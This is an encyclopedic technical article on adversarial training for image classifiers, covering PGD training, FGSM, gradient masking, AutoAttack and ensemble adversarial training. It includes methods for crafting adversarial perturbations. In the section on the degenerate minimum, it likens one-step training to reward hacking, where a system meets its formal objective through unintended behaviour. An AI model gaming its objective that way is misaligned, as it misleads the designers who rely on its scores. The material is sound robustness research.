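# Adversarial training and the trade-off between robustness and accuracy: TRADES, ensemble adversarial training and fast adversarial training

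## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to resist inputs that someone has deliberately altered to fool it. During training, an algorithm searches for small alterations that cause mistakes, and the model learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method mostly on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". Classifiers trained this way usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and the search for alterations takes a lot of computing time. Much of the later research is about how to reduce one of these drawbacks, or is part of a debate over whether the first is avoidable.

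Adversarial training addresses a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. For every picture they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Random noise did far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, they added so much noise that the digits were barely readable, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. Images made to fool one network also fooled others, at rates between 2% and 87% among six MNIST classifiers.

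### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, may change and knows, because any classifier fails if an attacker can repaint the whole picture. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides threat models into these three parts. In most work on images, the attacker wants any wrong answer. The attacker may usually change each pixel value by no more than a fixed amount ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. This is called an ℓ∞ budget because the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any one coordinate. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value independently by up to eight levels.

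In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the target model's parameters and gradients. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as each pixel changes. An attacker without this access can use a transfer attack, which involves computing adversarial examples on another model and trying them on the target. Carlini and colleagues advise testing against white-box attacks, following the old cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

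The ℓ∞ budget is a crude model of what real attackers can do, as researchers who use it concede. Someone disguising malware, for example, must keep the program working but doesn't need it to look like the original. These researchers defend the budget because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. Robustness within the budget does not imply robustness against those attackers.

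A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it gets right. Its robust accuracy is, strictly, the share that it gets right under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. In practice, researchers run a particular attack and report the share of images that the network still gets right. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might have fooled the network on more images, so the figure can be interpreted only if the attack is named.

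Most of the measurements use four image datasets. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky documents in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, including 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with only 500 training images per class. Tiny-ImageNet has 64×64 images in 200 classes, also with 500 training images per class, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*. The 2012 edition of ImageNet, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, has 1,431,167 labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

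### The training problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the change that the attacker adds, and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the permitted change that most increases the model's loss on the image, with the weights fixed. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the average loss low even under these worst-case changes. An algorithm can alternate between the two by attacking each batch of images, then updating the weights as usual on the altered images instead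 of the originals.

If the inner maximum were computed exactly and the resulting loss on a dataset were close to zero, no permitted change to that data could fool the model. For deep networks, the inner maximum can't be computed exactly at scale, and adversarial training methods differ largely in how they approximate it.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier the inner problem takes a few lines. Let f(x) = w·x, with a positive score meaning class +1 and a negative score class −1. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the answer is correct. Adding δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum with one term for each input. The attacker controls each term separately and can push it down to −ε|wᵢ| by setting δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). Adding up the terms gives the worst margin:

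y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (1, −2, 0.5), and the input x = (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) has label y = +1. The clean margin is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30, so the classifier is correct. The absolute values of the weights sum to 3.5, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.1 can reduce the margin by up to 0.35. The input (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) gives this worst-case margin of −0.05, and the classifier predicts the wrong class. Any ε above 0.30/3.5, or about 0.086, is enough to cause the error.

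There are eight ways to move all three inputs by exactly 0.1 up or down, and only one of them flips the answer. The next worst leaves a margin of 0.05. Random noise is therefore less likely than an attack to flip the answer, and the gap widens with the number of inputs, because random changes mostly cancel while the attacker's all push the score the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker can shift the score by εmn without moving any single input by more than ε. For a CIFAR image, n is 3,072. They tested the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%.

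### One large step or many small ones

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks behave nearly enough like linear functions for the same trick to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) puts the gradient of the loss where the linear case has the weights:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss at the starting point. For the linear classifier above, this is the exact worst case. For a small neural network on MNIST it was not exact, but the network still misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training the same kind of network on such examples reduced the error under attack to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error between 86% and 90%. This is good evidence that the maximum in the training problem matters and that an average over random changes would not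 be enough.

The weak point of FGSM is that it reads the slope once, at the original image, and then travels the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves by a smaller step α, reads the slope again, and repeats:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Π is the projection. If a pixel differs from its original value by more than ε, the projection clips it back to that limit. PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps. Runs often start at a random point within ε of the original image.

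FGSM and PGD would end at the same point if the loss were linear. Suppose instead that moving one pixel by δ changes the loss by 6δ − 100δ², and that the budget is 0.1. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel by the full 0.1, overshoots the peak, and ends with a loss 0.4 lower than at the start, which makes the image easier to classify. PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches δ = 0.03, where the slope is zero, and stays there with the loss 0.09 higher than at the start.

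*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks in its tests were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and concludes that this refutes the linear explanation of adversarial examples. That seems right for the strict form of the explanation. The finding is still compatible with FGSM's success rate, since the gradient can be a useful guide even if the linear approximation isn't accurate over the whole perturbation budget.

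PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss that is not the highest one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This has held up fairly well for the networks they trained, but it failed as a general rule for testing other people's defences because of gradient masking.

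### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD both need gradients that point in a useful direction. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) describes gradient masking as the case where the gradient is too small, too noisy or aimed in the wrong direction. The attack then fails to find adversarial examples that still exist, so the model looks robust. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) showed that transfer attacks can get around this problem. Examples computed on a substitute model with usable gradients fooled one masked defence at rates up to 71%.

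Some designers build in gradient masking, for instance by adding a processing step that has no derivative. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that it can also arise unintentionally in models trained on one-step attacks. Rounding can cause it too. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. A computer eventually rounds it to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

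*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common this was. It examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks adapted to each broke six of them completely and the other partly. PGD adversarial training was one of the two that did not mask gradients, and it kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

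Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence may be masking its gradients: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, or a much larger perturbation budget does not cause many more errors. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that passing is not reliable evidence of robustness, because some defences that mask their gradients show none of the signs. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the signs might not cover every case.

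### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adapting an attack to every new defence takes skill and time, and the researchers with the most reason to do it are those who proposed the defence and would prefer the attack to fail. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) offers a fixed minimum test instead. Its method, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no manual tuning and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

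Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. The step starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, if progress has stalled, the algorithm halves the step and resumes from the altered image with the highest loss so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that divides the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes neither the model's decisions nor this ratio, so the attack still gets a useful gradient when the model is extremely confident. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

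One CIFAR-10 classifier in their study illustrates the value of combining different attacks. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and its robust accuracy was 79.67% against the cross-entropy version alone but 40.22% against all four attacks together.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models, and for all but one it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry's group trained with PGD fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, while another defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. The three-point drop is a small correction to a real result, but the larger drops mean that several published improvements were not real.

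RobustBench, a public leaderboard, made AutoAttack the common test of robustness. Its main ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop for each input, because such designs tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. The leaderboard therefore does not cover those defences, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still describes reliable evaluation as contested.

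AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that RobustBench accepts. It measured 18.50% robust accuracy for one of them, with Square Attack causing most of the drop, but thirty restarts of Square Attack alone lowered the figure to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy found by the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the leaderboard records any lower figure from an outside attack.

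RobustBench remains the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). PGD scores still appear beside AutoAttack scores, and the two can rank models differently. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports measurements on 1,000 ImageNet images in which a wide residual network scored 48.4% under 100-step PGD and a small transformer, XCiT-S12, scored 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, the transformer scored higher, with 43.1% against the residual network's 42.4%.

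## PGD adversarial training, the slow reference method

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to approximate the inner maximization in their training problem. Researchers usually compare later methods with the resulting one, PGD adversarial training. It is slow because each update to the model changes which alterations increase its loss the most, so the algorithm can't compute the altered images once and reuse them.

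### The training loop

For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds a random change to every image, within the budget ε.
2. It runs N steps of PGD from there to find a permitted change that raises the loss.
3. It holds the altered images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and takes an ordinary training step that lowers the loss.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two colour levels each, with a budget of eight levels. Seven steps add up to 14 levels, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget or change direction on the way. For MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. They saw no benefit in restarting the attack from several points within a batch, because the next pass through the data would start from a new random point.

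### Why the weight update can treat the attack as fixed

Step 3 treats the altered image as a constant, although it depends on the weights. If the weights move slightly, the worst change to the image may move too, and it is not obvious that the update can ignore this. Mądry and colleagues justify the shortcut with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. Write φ(θ) for the robust loss on one image, meaning the largest loss that any permitted change can cause. If exactly one change δ* causes that loss, and the loss varies smoothly with the weights, then

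∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

In other words, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst-case input.

We can check the shortcut on the linear classifier from the previous section, which has weights (1, −2, 0.5). The attack moved the input from (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The exact worst-case margin is w·x − ε‖w‖₁, and its gradient with respect to the weights is x − ε·sign(w) = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The shortcut treats the attacked input as fixed and differentiates w·(0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which gives the same vector. The gradients agree because the worst-case perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, and a small enough update doesn't change any sign.

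The shortcut can fail when two changes tie for the highest loss. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives a minimal example with one weight θ, one number δ that the attacker chooses between −1 and 1, and a loss of θδ. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update lowers θ, say to −0.1. The attacker can then switch to δ = −1, which raises the loss to 0.1.

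In that example θ = 0 was already the best value, so no update could have helped. Ties can also cause an update to raise the robust loss when a different update would lower it. Suppose a model has two weights, and two changes to the image cause equal loss, with weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of 0.01 against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 0.05 but raises the second by 0.03, so the robust loss, which is the larger of the two, rises. A step of 0.01 against (1, 0) would have lowered both losses by 0.01.

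Mądry and colleagues overlooked this case when they stated, as a corollary, that stepping against a nonzero gradient at any worst-case change lowers the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample that holds at every learning rate. Mądry and colleagues had shown that moving the weights along the gradient raises the robust loss, and inferred that moving them the opposite way lowers it. That inference is valid for a smooth function, but the robust loss has a kink at a tie and can rise in both directions there.

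Another version of the theorem covers ties when the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. In this version, the gradient at any one of the tied changes is a valid subgradient, a substitute for the gradient at a kink. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses this version. Methods that follow subgradients with shrinking steps can reach the minimum of a convex function even if some steps raise the loss. However, the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so this version does not make the argument valid for deep networks.

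Mądry and colleagues acknowledged two further gaps. Their networks contain units such as ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input and therefore have a kink at zero. This is probably harmless, since training almost never lands exactly on a kink. PGD may also stop at a local maximum instead of the true worst case. They reply that the update still lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found. This is a weaker result, because the loss at some other example may rise. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the attack falls far short of the maximum, and notes that practitioners usually stop the attack early.

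Near-ties seem to be common in real networks. In Mądry's restart experiment, the end points had similar losses but were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and their directions were nearly perpendicular. This matters because the theorem assumes a single worst case. Even if exact ties are rare, a near-tie means the formula holds only for very small updates, perhaps smaller than the ones used in training.

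In practice the method works better than this theory suggests. In Mądry's experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. Latorre and colleagues designed an alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction, which uses several adversarial examples to choose each update. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. But PGD did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

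Proofs that the whole procedure converges cover much simpler cases. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove convergence for two-layer networks on linearly separable data, using a modified loss for the attack. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that the process may never converge, even with a linear classifier. In their analysis, the attacker and the trainer take turns, each making the best response to the other's last move. PGD adversarial training changes the weights only a little between attacks, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't directly apply to it.

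### Accuracy and network size

Mądry and colleagues trained two residual networks on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. The table gives their accuracy on test images, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
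| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Compared with ordinary training, PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under PGD-20 from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Training on FGSM examples gave no robustness against PGD, and the FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which a network can learn to recognise without becoming robust to anything else.

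Transfer attacks were much weaker than white-box ones. The wide robust network had 64.2% accuracy on PGD-7 examples made from an independently trained copy of it, compared with 50.0% on examples made with its own gradients. On examples from an ordinarily trained network of the same design, it had 86.0% accuracy, only slightly below its clean accuracy.

The size of the network matters because robust classification is harder than ordinary classification. A robust classifier has to put the whole box of permitted changes around each training image, rather than just the image itself, on the correct side of the boundary between classes, which may take a much more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a very small network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubling its size. Some small networks that could learn the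 digits under ordinary training failed under PGD training and gave the same answer for every image, while larger networks succeeded.

On CIFAR-10 even the narrow network learned something useful. Widening it raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under PGD-20 by only 2.1, while the average loss on the adversarial training examples fell from 1.11 to 0.0218. The wide network had nearly solved the training problem, but it still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack. Its main weakness was that robustness on the training images did not carry over to new ones. Later researchers found that robustness on test images can even decline late in training, which they call robust overfitting.

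The robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported has held up well against outside attacks. In *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), they released a trained network and invited other researchers to break it. Ten random restarts lowered its accuracy under PGD-20 from 47.04% to 45.21%, and the strongest attack on the leaderboard, from August 2018, lowered it to 44.71%. For the MNIST network in *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the lowest accuracy under attack fell from 89.62% in November 2017 to 88.00% in August 2021.

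### The cost of the attack

Ordinary training computes one gradient for each batch. An attack with N steps adds N more, so the seven-step CIFAR-10 recipe needs eight gradient computations for each update. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, describe the slowdown as roughly a factor of N. When they timed the original CIFAR-10 code on their own hardware, one pass through the training images took 1,456 seconds, and the full run of about 205 passes took 4,966 minutes, or nearly three and a half days.

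The attack accounts for only part of that time, because the recipe also used a wide network and a long training schedule. Wong and colleagues kept the same number of attack steps but used a different network, a shorter schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, and reached 45% robust accuracy in about 17 minutes. The attack still multiplies the computation needed for each pass over the data, which matters more as networks and datasets grow.

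Most proposals for faster training therefore reduce the number of attack steps or reuse their gradients. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) proposes dropping the search for adversarial examples. It estimates the most harmful directions from the pattern of active units in the network, without computing gradients with respect to the pixels, and penalises the network for reacting to changes in those directions.

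### What the network learns

The robust MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its weights. Its first layer had 32 filters, which normally combine neighbouring pixels to detect patterns such as edges. After PGD training, the network used only three of them, each with a single nonzero weight. Each of the three therefore acted on one pixel at a time, passing on its value if it was above a threshold and otherwise outputting zero.

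Thresholding suits MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white. If the threshold is 0.5 and the budget is 0.3, an attack can't push a pixel with value 0.1 above the threshold, so the first layer removes the change. The network also learned to predict some classes less readily, probably those that are easiest to attack. Mądry and colleagues tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled that network on every test image, so the thresholds may help but are not enough by themselves.

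Colour photographs have no equally simple solution. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, looked at what networks learn from them by studying features that several classes share, such as wheels, which are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck". The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. For each class, Wei and colleagues averaged these products over test images under attack to get a list of how much each feature contributes to that class. They then measured how similar the lists were for every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. With ten classes the total can't exceed 90, and a higher total means that the classes rely more on the same features.

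They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes with a budget of 8/255. After ten passes the similarity score was 16.7 and robust accuracy was 36.9%. At the most robust point in training, the score had risen to 25.6 and robust accuracy to 47.8%. By the end, the score had fallen to 9.0 and robust accuracy to 42.5%. Shared features rose and fell in the same way with larger budgets. The score also fell between the most robust point and the end of training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and in a small vision transformer. With a budget of only 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the networks from those two points hardly differed.

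Wei and colleagues explain the pattern through the training labels. When a label assigns all the probability to "automobile", the loss penalises any probability the network gives to "truck". Early in training, a wheel detector still lowers the loss because it helps rule out the eight other classes. Once the loss is low, part of what remains comes from features like wheels that also raise the score of a wrong class, so training reduces the network's reliance on them. The network then depends on features that belong to only one class, such as the shape of a car's roof, and has fewer other features to use when an attack disturbs those.

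They support this with a simplified model of three classes, where each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares one. When the budget exceeds a certain threshold, adversarial training sets the weight on the shared features to zero. Yet raising that weight, up to the weight on the class's own feature, would always make a correct answer under attack more likely. Minimizing the training loss can therefore remove features that would help, though the model is far simpler than a real network.

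Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from another network's graded predictions, provides a partial test. An automobile's label can then include some probability for "truck". The best and last networks trained this way relied on shared features to a similar extent. This fits the explanation, but graded labels also change other aspects of training, and most of the remaining evidence is a correlation between shared features and robustness. Wei and colleagues also report much lower scores for networks with ordinary training, but they measured those on clean images, so the comparison is loose.

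### Limits of the robustness

A network trained with one budget may have little protection against larger perturbations. The robust MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above the training budget of 0.3, perhaps because its thresholds fitted that value closely. Accuracy declined more gradually on CIFAR-10.

Robustness may not extend to other kinds of change either. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot if the others stay nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues first reported that their MNIST network was quite accurate even with an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, but they corrected this in a later version of the paper. Changes of that size can turn a digit into a different one, so high accuracy should have been a warning sign. PGD had probably failed because the threshold filters masked the gradient, and an attack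 that uses no gradients showed that the network was much weaker, though still more robust than an ordinary network. The ℓ∞ results for the same network held up, so robustness measurements can be reliable under one threat model even when gradients are masked under another. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) accordingly describes adversarial training as giving good robustness "at least" against the type of change used in training.

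Even for that type of change, the evidence comes from attacks, not proof, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Wong and colleagues checked the approximation on a small MNIST network, using an exact method that determines whether any permitted change can fool the network on a given image. They trained the network with PGD at a budget of 0.3 and checked it at 0.1. Its accuracy was 97.66% under PGD, but its exact robust accuracy was 96.7%, so PGD had failed to find a successful change for about one image in a hundred. The exact calculation would have taken too long at a budget of 0.3 or for networks trained on larger datasets such as CIFAR-10.

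## Training on other models' adversarial examples

PGD training requires a lot of computation, which was hardest to manage on ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which describes itself as the first work to scale the method to that dataset, used 53 workers. Before then, researchers trained ImageNet classifiers on one-step attacks to make them robust. These classifiers seemed robust until others attacked them with images computed on different networks. Tramèr's group explained the failure and proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the adversarial examples from other, fixed models.

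### One-step training on ImageNet

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained small networks on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM examples. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the idea to Inception v3, a large image classifier. In each batch of 32 images they replaced 16 with attacked versions, computed from the network's current weights, and minimized a weighted average of the losses:

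[ Σ over clean images of L + λ · Σ over attacked images of L ] / (m − k + λk)

The batch size is m = 32, the number of attacked images is k = 16, and the weight of each attacked image is λ = 0.3, so attacked images carried about 23% of the total weight. The budget varied at random from image to image, up to 16 colour levels, because networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to changes of exactly that size.

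Training on FGSM itself caused the problem that Mądry's group also saw on CIFAR-10: the network was more accurate on FGSM examples, with 88.7% at eight levels, than on clean images, with 76.6%. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change and so gives the label away. They switched to a one-step attack that doesn't need the correct label and instead moves the image towards the class that the network considers least likely:

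x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

where y_LL is the least likely class. The effect disappeared in their tests. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) nevertheless reports label leaking from attacks that had no access to the true labels, and suggests that it is a natural result of one-step training.

One-step training with the least-likely-class attack seemed to work very well. With perturbations of 16 levels, it raised the network's accuracy under that attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. But a multi-step version of the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%, barely above the 0.7% of an ordinary network. Kurakin's team also tried training on multi-step examples but saw no benefit.

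Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the network had some indirect protection against transfer attacks, so its weakness to multi-step attacks might not matter much in practice. Among FGSM images that fooled one Inception v3, 56% also fooled a separately trained copy, compared with 13% for the multi-step least-likely-class attack. An attacker without the network's weights would therefore have to rely mostly on one-step attacks, which the network appeared to resist.

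### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr and colleagues tested that conclusion and found it was wrong. They attacked the same adversarially trained Inception v3 with one-step examples at a budget of 16/256. The model misclassified 26.6% of examples computed with its own gradients, but 36.3% of those computed on an undefended Inception v4. The white-box attack did worse than the transfer attack, which suggests gradient masking.

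The cause lies in what one-step training minimizes. It replaces the inner maximum of the robust training problem with the loss at a single point, the one where the attack lands. That loss can be small because no permitted change does much harm, which is the intended outcome. It can also be small because the attack lands in the wrong place:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The training loss is equally low in both cases, so minimising it does not necessarily produce the robust network. Tramèr's group called the unwanted outcome a degenerate minimum.

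A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker may change the pixel by up to 0.1 in either direction. The loss is 3 at −0.1, falls almost to zero just before the clean image, rises over a tiny bump just after it, and falls to zero by +0.1. At the clean image, the loss slopes up towards the bump, so FGSM moves the pixel to +0.1, where the loss is zero. One-step training then has no loss to reduce, although a change of −0.1 would fool the network.

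The evidence suggests that the network scores well because training makes the attack produce weaker examples, not simply because the network memorises what FGSM examples look like. One-step examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3 gave an error rate of 39.2% on an Inception v4 that had never been trained on adversarial examples. Examples computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 gave only 31.1% on the same network. Tramèr and colleagues compare this weakening of the attack with reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

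### Measuring the effect

One measure of how weak the one-step attack had become is its loss as a share of the highest loss that a multi-step attack found, averaged over 1,000 test images. This share was 19% on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, a second large classifier, it fell from 17% to 8%. The multi-step attack may have missed the true maximum, so the real shares could be even lower.

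After adversarial training, the one-step attack was weaker because the gradient pointed in a less useful direction. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, dropped from 0.13 to 0.02. The loss around each image did not flatten, as the average gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17.

If the misleading slopes exist only close to the clean image, an attack should do better by reading the slope from somewhere else. This is the idea of R+FGSM, which takes a small random step first:

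x′ = x + α·sign(z), where z is random noise

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

In the one-pixel example with α = 0.05, the random step lands at −0.05 half the time. From there the attack follows the slope to −0.1, where the loss is 3. The other half of the time, the random step lands at +0.05, and the attack moves back to the clean image and fails.

On ImageNet, with α set to half the budget and the least-likely-class attack in place of FGSM, the random step raised the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8% and that of the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 from 21.4% to 37.5%. The error of undefended networks rose less, with Inception v3 going from 69.6% to 80.0%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step caused 58.3% error on the adversarially trained Inception v3, so a random first step helped the attacker more against that network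 than a first step along the gradient.

The same pattern appeared on MNIST, where one-step training lowered the loss ratio for every network design tested, in two cases to 0%. The problem was milder in a network that randomly deleted some input pixels during training. The ratio fell from 25% to 8% with the deletion and from 23% to 1% without it. The deletion probably made the training examples more varied. Tramèr and colleagues did not use it on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it seriously hurt accuracy there.

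An MNIST network trained on R+FGSM examples, which take little compute to generate, had over 90% accuracy on such examples but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps. Wong and colleagues later made one-step training work by using a different random start and step size.

### Fixed source models

Before training, Tramèr and colleagues chose a few ordinary networks and kept their weights fixed. For each batch, the algorithm randomly picks either one of these networks or the network in training and computes one-step adversarial examples on it. It then replaces half of the batch with these examples and updates the weights of the network in training as usual.

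Adversarial examples computed on a fixed network don't depend on the weights being trained. The network in training therefore can't weaken them by distorting its own gradients, and has to classify them correctly to lower the loss. For the same reason, the weight update doesn't need Danskin's theorem to justify it. The drawback is that these batches no longer involve an inner maximization, so the network learns to resist perturbations computed on a few other networks, and these may be far from its own worst case.

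The fixed networks' gradients can be computed once for the whole training set. With three fixed networks, only one batch in four then needs a fresh attack. Tramèr's team did not use this shortcut. Their Inception v3 models took 280 passes through the data to converge, compared with 187 for Kurakin's one-step model, partly because the batches were smaller and the examples harder.

### What the theorem assumes

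Training on a few attackers helps only if the resulting robustness extends to others. Tramèr's group supported this with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and are then used on another. Here each fixed attacker Aᵢ supplies one kind of data, and a future attacker A* supplies the data at test time. In simplified form, the theorem bounds the future loss with high probability:

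loss under A* ≤ training loss + disc + terms that shrink as the training set grows

The term disc, the discrepancy, measures how differently the future attacker behaves:

disc = (1/k) Σᵢ max over h₁, h₂ of | P(h₁ and h₂ agree on Aᵢ's images) − P(h₁ and h₂ agree on A*'s images) |

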